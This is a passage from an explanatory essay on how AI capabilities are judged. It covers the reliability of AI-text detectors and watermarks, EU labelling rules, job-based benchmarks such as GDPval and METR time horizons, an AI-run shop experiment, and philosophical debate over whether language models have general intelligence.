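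Leading models are still far from that point. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged almost no human ones. By the first inequality, TV must have been about 0.97 or more for those texts. The readers who were only guessing therefore performed far below the theoretical limit.

### How often an accusation is right

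If few of the accounts on a website were machines, suspicious users would mostly accuse other humans. The same can happen with a much better detector. One that catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones could still flag mostly human texts in a batch of 10,000, if few enough of them were written by machines.

| Machine texts among the 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accusations that are right |
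|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 95 | 99 | 49% |

A lower false-positive rate helps far more than a higher catch rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human text in 10,000, about 99% of the texts it flagged would be machine-written, even if machines wrote only one text in a hundred.

Testing the same person repeatedly also increases the risk of a false positive. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its mistakes are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. A teacher would use the extra evidence properly by considering the essays together rather than acting on any single flag.

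### Detectors' errors and who suffers from them

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less than 1% of ordinary English prose written by people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes an independent check of Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when machine text should have been very rare. Pangram 4 flagged two pages (0.01%), while a free detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages (about 8%), so the reliability of an accusation depends heavily on which detector the accuser used.

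Isley and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on applications written before ChatGPT was available. Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%. Both error rates were much higher when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed". In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector flagged any of 200 human texts, though with so few texts the true false-positive rate could still be above 1%. Desai and colleagues report no false positives for Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 texts, but one of them works for Pangram.

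Detectors do worse on less common material, such as non-English text and mathematics. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine-written texts in one non-English set. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested simple classifiers on proofs by leading AI models, and the best classifier caught 31% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Some people have been more likely than others to be falsely accused. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Isley and colleagues found no such difference with current detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) is about a similar problem for autistic writers, but it tested a detector from 2019. It also mentions a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they regularly used detectors.

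A student falsely accused of using AI may fail a course, and it is hard to prove that one didn't use it. Drafts and notes help, but not everybody keeps them. In May 2026 people accused an entrant in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the entrant's story, was ridiculed for asking Claude whether an AI had written it. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, since newer models are good at identifying AI writing. Even if a model is accurate across thousands of texts, its verdict doesn't settle a disputed case, and an investigator should also look at drafts and talk to the author.

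### Watermarks and provenance records

A reader can look for evidence that the AI's developer has deliberately left in the text, instead of guessing from style. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. A text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark some of these candidates as favoured, and the model chooses them slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear.

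Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example with eight such choices, of which seven match the key in the watermarked text and four match in an ordinary text. If each choice in an ordinary text has an even chance of matching, seven or more would match by luck about 3.5% of the time. That is weak evidence, but with 70 matches out of 80 the probability would be less than one in a hundred billion. As with other detectors, the result is clearer with more text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, says that the drafters of the European code on marking discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, with the main developers, because a watermark could harm the quality of very short texts.

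Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark, based on Google DeepMind's method, for new Claude models, according to Simons (2026) in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. Google and OpenAI also use the SynthID watermark for images.

A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file that identifies the camera or program that made the file and describes how people have edited it since. The record is usually in a format called C2PA. The signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether the file has changed, but it doesn't guarantee that the issuer told the truth.

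Both methods give evidence of origin, not of quality or of how much a person contributed. Anthropic says a mark means that Claude may have processed a text, not that Claude wrote it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that a person wrote and Claude only tidied up could carry a mark. A missing mark shows even less, since many texts come from older models or from developers who don't use watermarks.

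### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty now covers both. Content already in circulation before August doesn't need a mark, according to another law firm, Cobalt.

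The rules for people who publish AI content are narrower. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says that they have had to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest since 2 August. Users must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The code is voluntary and suggests ways to comply. Barnes & Thornburg, a third firm, notes that text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The act doesn't generally require a novelist or a student to disclose the use of AI, though a publisher or university may.

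### Work by a person and a machine together

Much writing is now partly human and partly machine-made. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to one American master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated, although the programme prohibited this. Other applicants will have used AI only to correct their grammar.

Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. A person might write a story in their own words from a machine's plot, or give a machine their own argument to write up. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged who wrote the prose in 81% of cases where an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas, compared with at least 96% in the other combinations. Current models differ much more in recognising a machine's ideas behind human prose, which Fable 5.2 did 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%.

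Some apparent detection errors are disagreements about what counts as AI-written. In Desai and colleagues' data, prose counted as AI-written if a model had edited it at all, even though the lightest edits typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing. The two can therefore label the same document differently even when the model's edits are fully known. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human research abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Those flags are false accusations if the rule forbids only having a machine write the abstract, but not if it forbids all use of AI.

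Asking judges which of two texts a human wrote has no right answer if both texts mix human and AI work. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning about half of them that a detector would check the result. Other people then compared pairs of pieces and chose the "human" one, without knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. With only 21 writers, this small difference could come from a few individuals' styles. The study also can't measure the judges' accuracy, because no piece was written by a human alone.

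A person can also contribute by selecting from a machine's output. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink in which people's ability to recognise AI work depended on whether somebody had picked the AI's best attempts beforehand. If an editor has a model write a hundred poems and prints the best one, the model wrote every word, but the poem is good partly because of the editor's taste. Even if readers can't tell it from a human poem, that shows very little about the other 99.

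## Doing a person's job as the test

Employers often care whether a machine can do the work, not whether it could pass for a person. In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" for human-level AI. Programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people do for pay, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

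Nilsson's lecture slides give a wide range of example jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers Nilsson's test more demanding than one Goertzel proposed, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

Machines have taken over some jobs without being intelligent. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators, and automatic exchanges replaced most telephone operators. Enough such machines could raise Nilsson's fraction even if each could do only one job. Nilsson therefore urged researchers to build systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

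### Ng's version

The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a more practical version, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge designs several days of remote work for either a machine or a skilled professional. The test-taker gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software, and might, for example, train as a call centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

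Unlike in a Turing test, the machine doesn't have to hide that it is a machine. Ng points out that programs in the Loebner contest, a yearly Turing test, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which is no use to an employer. He kept Turing's idea of a judge who can ask for anything. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published benchmarks, but they can't prepare for a job the judge hasn't revealed.

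Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine has to do. A machine's success in a call centre is weak evidence that it could do accountancy, so a convincing result would need many judges and many jobs. A fair test would also need jobs that most people could learn in a few days.

### Deliverables, projects and delegated tasks

Running Ng's test for many jobs would be expensive, so researchers have mostly measured smaller pieces of work. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known benchmark, GDPval, in 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work at least as good as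 the professional's in 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

Because ties count as successes, a machine that equals the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would win 45%, lose 45% and score 55%. GPT-5.4's 83% is well above that.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Better harnesses may explain some of the rise. All three models now have successors, which may score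 higher.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. In October the agents, with no human intervention, finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

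### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, most of them in software. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results:

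chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model itself may finish them much faster.

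The horizon is far shorter if the user needs more reliability. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% and 5 minutes at 95%. GPT-5 showed a similar but smaller gap in 2025, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

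These figures depend on statistical choices. METR estimated in March that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10–15%, and that the 80% horizon should perhaps be about 20% higher. Adjustments of that size would shrink GPT-6 Astra's tenfold gap to between seven- and eightfold. The extrapolation to 90% and 95% is even less reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The extrapolated horizons fall within that range, where the simple curve is least trustworthy.

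The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

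Whether 50% reliability is useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a person gives a model a 12-hour task, spends one hour checking the result, and does the task from scratch if it is wrong. On average this takes the person 7 hours instead of 12 (1 hour of checking plus half of 12). If checking took as long as doing the task, the average would be 18 hours. A model that is right half the time can therefore be a valuable assistant even if it can't replace anyone.

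### Why the measurements disagree

| Measure | Work | Who judges it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single deliverables from 44 occupations | Experts in the occupation, blind | 83% at least as good as a professional's (GPT-5.4) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Human evaluators | 15.8% acceptable (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI's agents | Research tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI's own estimate | 46% finished without help (October 2026) |
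| Time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Mostly automatic scoring | 50% at 12 hours, 80% at 70 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |

The gap between 83% and 15.8% is too large to come only from differences between the models. The size of the unit of work probably explains more of it. If a project consisted of ten pieces of work, and a system did each acceptably 83% of the time with independent errors, it would complete only about 16% of projects. The close match with Fable 5's score is a coincidence, since the tasks are different and real errors aren't independent. But the calculation shows that the same system could earn both scores.

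GDPval's tasks are also more clearly specified than most work. Each task description includes the necessary files and explains what the client wants, while an employee often has to find this out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on work that its own staff needed done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. This evidence is more recent than the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores, but it comes from only one employer.

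The results also depend on whether people or automatic tests check the work. In August 2025 METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code had passed automatic tests on 38% of 18 software tasks. People reviewed code that had passed and found none of it ready to use, because of missing documentation, poor test coverage and similar faults. The model is old, but automatic tests can still miss problems they weren't written to check for.

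Some work has no automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

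OpenAI's 46% also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents can do eight out of ten easy tasks and two out of ten hard ones. If researchers delegate only the easy ones, the success rate is 80%. If they come to trust the agents and delegate equal numbers of both, it falls to 50%, although the agents are no worse. Some of the rise since March could have come from researchers learning what not to delegate. OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks may have changed.

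Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). An agent that needed one correction could count as leading the task in Anthropic's figures and as failing it in OpenAI's, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show which company's agents are better.

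### An AI in charge of a shop

Running a business combines many small tasks and can go on for months. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The model was good at some parts of the job, such as finding suppliers for unusual requests. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave Anthropic's employees a discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. The shop lost roughly a fifth of its starting money, and Anthropic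 concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

In a second phase later that year, newer models mostly avoided losing money. Anthropic partly credited procedures that made the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A human shopkeeper might need such rules too, so needing them doesn't show that the model was below human level, but the people who wrote the rules share credit for the result.

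The other AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months. That loss is hard to interpret because new shops often lose money and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager for comparison. The unpaid rent and the careless approval of leave are better evidence, because a competent manager would have avoided both even in a bad year.

### When the value of work moves

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would be hard to use as a test even with perfect measurements of what machines can do, because the value of work depends on prices and machines change prices. Suppose all work is worth 100 and machines outperform people at tasks worth 60. Competition between AI companies then cuts the total price of those tasks by nine tenths, to 6. The remaining work is still worth 40, so the machines' share is now 6 out of 46, or about 13%. The machines met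 the charter's definition before the price fell but not after, even though their abilities stayed the same.

This assumes customers buy the same amount as before. If they bought ten times as much of the cheaper work, it would be worth 60 again. The machines' share stays above half only if purchases grow to more than about 6.7 times the old amount. Farming shows that demand doesn't always grow enough. In 1900, roughly 40% of American workers were in agriculture. Machinery and other improvements have since made food much cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much, and farming is now about 1% of the economy.

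One reply is to use the list of tasks and their prices from a past date. Another is to count hours instead of value. The table compares these measures, assuming that each unit of work was originally worth the same and took a person one hour.

| Measure of the machines' share | At first | Price falls by nine tenths | Price falls and people buy ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 60% | 13% | 60% |
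| Tasks and prices fixed at the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hours that people would need for the same work | 60% | 60% | 94% |

A fixed list of jobs works for a while but becomes misleading as it ages. In 1800 roughly three quarters of American workers farmed, so a fleet of driverless farm machines could do most of the work on a list from that year, and nobody would call it AGI. A list from 2025 will eventually mislead in the same way. It will also omit new jobs, including any supervising AI. Developers can also train their systems for whatever jobs are on the list.

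Counting the hours that people actually work makes the problem worse. If people leave the 60 units of work to machines and spend all their time on the other 40, machines can do none of the work that people still do. The table instead counts the hours that people would need, but this gives too much weight to work that is easy for machines. A person who did one multiplication a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to do a billion of them, which a computer can do in about a second. By that measure, computers took over most of the world's work decades ago, although nearly all of it was work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

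Nilsson's fraction counts jobs, so it doesn't depend on prices. But the result changes with how the list divides jobs, since splitting "programmer" into five specialities would give that work five times the weight.

Of these options, a fixed list seems best for a claim about the near future, provided that the claim includes the date. For example, later prices can't falsify the claim that "these systems can do 60% of the work of 2025, at 2025 prices." Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem with their basket of goods, which they revise regularly instead of looking for a permanent one.

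### What low adoption shows

Some people judge AI by what employers do, arguing that if it could replace workers, employers would already have replaced them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities does. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

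The history of electricity shows that people can badly underestimate a technology if they judge it by its early use. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had arranged their factories around one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained the most from electricity only after they redesigned the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI adoption lags decades behind innovation in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

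Use of the same tool can also differ greatly between organisations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's AI agent for coding and other work, while use elsewhere is lower and less even. Because the tool is the same, its abilities alone can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from the kind of work people do, since OpenAI employs many programmers and Codex began as a programming tool.

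How much low adoption should count against a system depends on how long it has been available. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do a certain job. If it can't, there is a 99% chance that few firms will be using it for that job a year later, and if it can, the chance is still 90%, because firms are slow to change. Learning that few firms use it after a year should then lower the probability that it can do the job only from 50% to about 48%. After ten years, the chance of low use for a capable system might be 20%, and the same observation would lower the probability to about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show why slow organisations become a weaker explanation for low use over time. New firms have no old procedures to change, so some would build their business around a machine that did a job as well as people for less money.

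Slow organisations also can't explain AI's failures in direct trials. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In the group's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Regulation and office politics didn't cause the failures on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index either.

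Job losses are weak evidence that an AI system can do a person's job. In an essay for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Travel websites took business from travel agents even though the sites couldn't do most of what an agent did, because customers could now do the rest themselves. Davis concluded that measuring a system's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting its usefulness.

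Employment figures are also difficult to interpret because they are mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI intensively were more likely than others to be adding staff, but it also cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. Neither figure shows whether a machine can do any of those jobs.

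Firms can also adopt AI too early. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Enthusiastic users may also value a tool for reasons other than its ability to replace them. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, but many would probably give up at least as much to keep their computers.

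## From good performance to general intelligence: does the inference hold?

An employer can value a machine's work without asking what kind of mind, if any, produced it. Other people treat good work as evidence that the machine has general intelligence. In *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the best-known case for this inference. They are the four UC San Diego professors who announced that AGI is already here: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments with Jones.)

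### The argument, step by step

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. People attribute it to each other because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, and it doesn't have to work the way a human mind does.
4. Demanding more of machines than of people would be a bias.
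5. Current language models behave in ways that would lead anyone to credit a person with general intelligence.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

The first five statements don't guarantee the sixth. The argument makes most sense as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose measles from a fever and a particular rash. It succeeds if general intelligence explains the models' behaviour better than anything else.

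Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. There is no exact threshold, but clear cases show roughly where it lies, since humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

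Johnson describes three grades of evidence that Chen and colleagues consider. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert grade requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman grade requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models had reached the first two grades by early 2026, and that the third is unnecessary because hardly any human reaches it.

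They also answer ten objections. Readers quoted or summarised several of the answers in a discussion on a philosophy site, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models have no internal model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and paralysis did not reduce Stephen Hawking's intelligence |
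| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would be intelligent |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too |

The alien on the radio is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires limbs. Hawking is a weaker example, because he spent his childhood learning about the world with a healthy body. Will Conner, one of the readers, added that the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence requires a system to act, receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt, not that it requires limbs.

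The reply about chess doesn't address the objection, because Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone learns new skills. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess in a year.

### One ability or many?

The first premise, that humans have general intelligence, can be questioned, even though it sounds obvious. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes a milder position, calling human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities". It concludes that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

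What it means to call a model generally intelligent depends on what general intelligence is. If it is just a large enough collection of abilities, anyone who has tested those abilities has little left to infer. The claim summarises the test results and implies nothing about untested abilities. If general intelligence is instead an underlying capacity that produces the abilities, the claim also implies, for example, that a model that can pass a law exam could learn to work in a law office.

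Chen and colleagues' definition fits the first reading, which makes their conclusion easier to defend. Many people who hear that AI has "human-level intelligence" will assume the second. The evidence for that is weaker, because machines often have one ability but lack others that usually accompany it in people.

### A machine that only remembers

Even perfect behaviour wouldn't prove intelligence if something unintelligent could produce it. Claude Shannon and the AI pioneer John McCarthy sketched such a machine in 1956, and Ned Block worked out the idea in 1981. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party always makes sense, for the machine to draw its replies from. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

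When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. The machine can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it will ever say.

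An obvious complaint is that Block was inventing a new meaning for "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by behaviour. He answered with a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop thinking he was a chess genius, without changing what they meant by "genius".

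Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as humans do. He imagined Martians who behave like people but whose minds work quite differently, and said it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out intelligence only in systems that produce their behaviour in one particular way, so it is compatible with Chen and colleagues' third premise.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the same example against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. A large enough table could do every task that involves only typing, so Maudlin is right that this fails as a definition. But an inference to the best explanation can still hold when another explanation is merely possible. Doctors diagnose measles even though stage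 make-up could produce the same rash.

### Could a real machine work this way?

Block discussed the size of his table. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a table of much shorter conversations would be too large to build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table of all 100-word conversations drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

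A language model is tiny by comparison. One with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Choi puts a 100-word reply at about 1,300 bits, so the same space could hold about 12 billion replies. By Block's estimate of the number of sentences, that would cover one in 80,000 of the twenty-word remarks a judge might open with, and none of the judge's later remarks.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this limit to defend the Turing test. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) adds the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No physical machine could break this condition for long. Shieber estimated that even a table filling the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

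Shieber also explained how a few questions can reveal a general ability. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random hit the red part of a board, then the red part is almost certainly more than half of it. Similarly, a machine that had sensible answers to only half of all possible questions would have about one chance in a million of answering 20 random ones sensibly. This works only if the machine's makers can't predict the questions, so it fails if the judge asks what everyone else asks.

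Block replied to objections about the machine's size that his point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. He also suggested that a much smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. This worry is more relevant to real systems, since a language model can't have memorised every conversation but could have memorised a great deal and improvised the rest badly.

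*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference between memory and method with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. It can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but anyone who knows how to multiply can. Choi proposes a measure of this difference, which he calls intelligence density:

intelligence density = log N / C

A system's density is log₂ N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its complete description in bits. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01. The density falls as the table grows. A procedure for multiplying stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density rises without limit. Choi says such a system "knows" multiplication.

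A language model also stays the same size however many questions people ask it. That counts in its favour only if it answers new questions correctly. Choi's formula can't establish whether it does, so researchers have to check by asking the model new questions or by looking inside it.

### Does the mechanism explain the behaviour away?

Maudlin doesn't accept that size matters. He wrote on Daily Nous that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs and still be smaller than the visible universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

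In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that good performance isn't enough to show that a language model has general intelligence. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so intelligence has no rival as an explanation of human behaviour. But people built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, which Vannacci considers enough to explain what the models do. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

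No computer program could meet this requirement, because its code and data account for everything it does. Vannacci says AGI isn't impossible in principle, but his test rules it out for any machine that engineers understand. People would fail the test too if we had a complete theory of the brain, unless we counted them as intelligent by definition.

"It predicts the next token" also describes a model's task, not its method. *Representation in large language models* makes a similar distinction. A model could predict the last word of a detective story from word frequencies or by working out who did it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that researchers have found circuits in language models that support multi-step reasoning. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic studied how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing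 Dallas. The model first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A table of stored sentences wouldn't behave this way. The finding covers simple questions, though, and doesn't show that models reason this way whenever they seem to be reasoning.

Salvaggio objects that the argument is circular, because engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. The objection is a good reason to distrust signs that are easy to fake, such as a thoughtful tone, but it is weaker when a sign is hard to produce without the ability. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, since the program either runs or doesn't.

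Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, while intelligence in this debate means being able to reason, learn and solve problems. A system might do all of that without feeling anything, and an animal that can do little of it can still suffer. Choi explicitly leaves consciousness out of his definition of intelligence, and Block's argument is about thought and reason. Salvaggio worries that the public will hear "AGI" as a claim about self-awareness. Chen and colleagues' evidence could not establish self-awareness, and pointing out that the models may feel nothing does not refute their conclusion.

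### What an exam shows in a person and in a machine

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can have construct validity for one group but not for another. For example, an English spelling test measures spelling in native speakers, but in beginners it mostly measures how much English they know.

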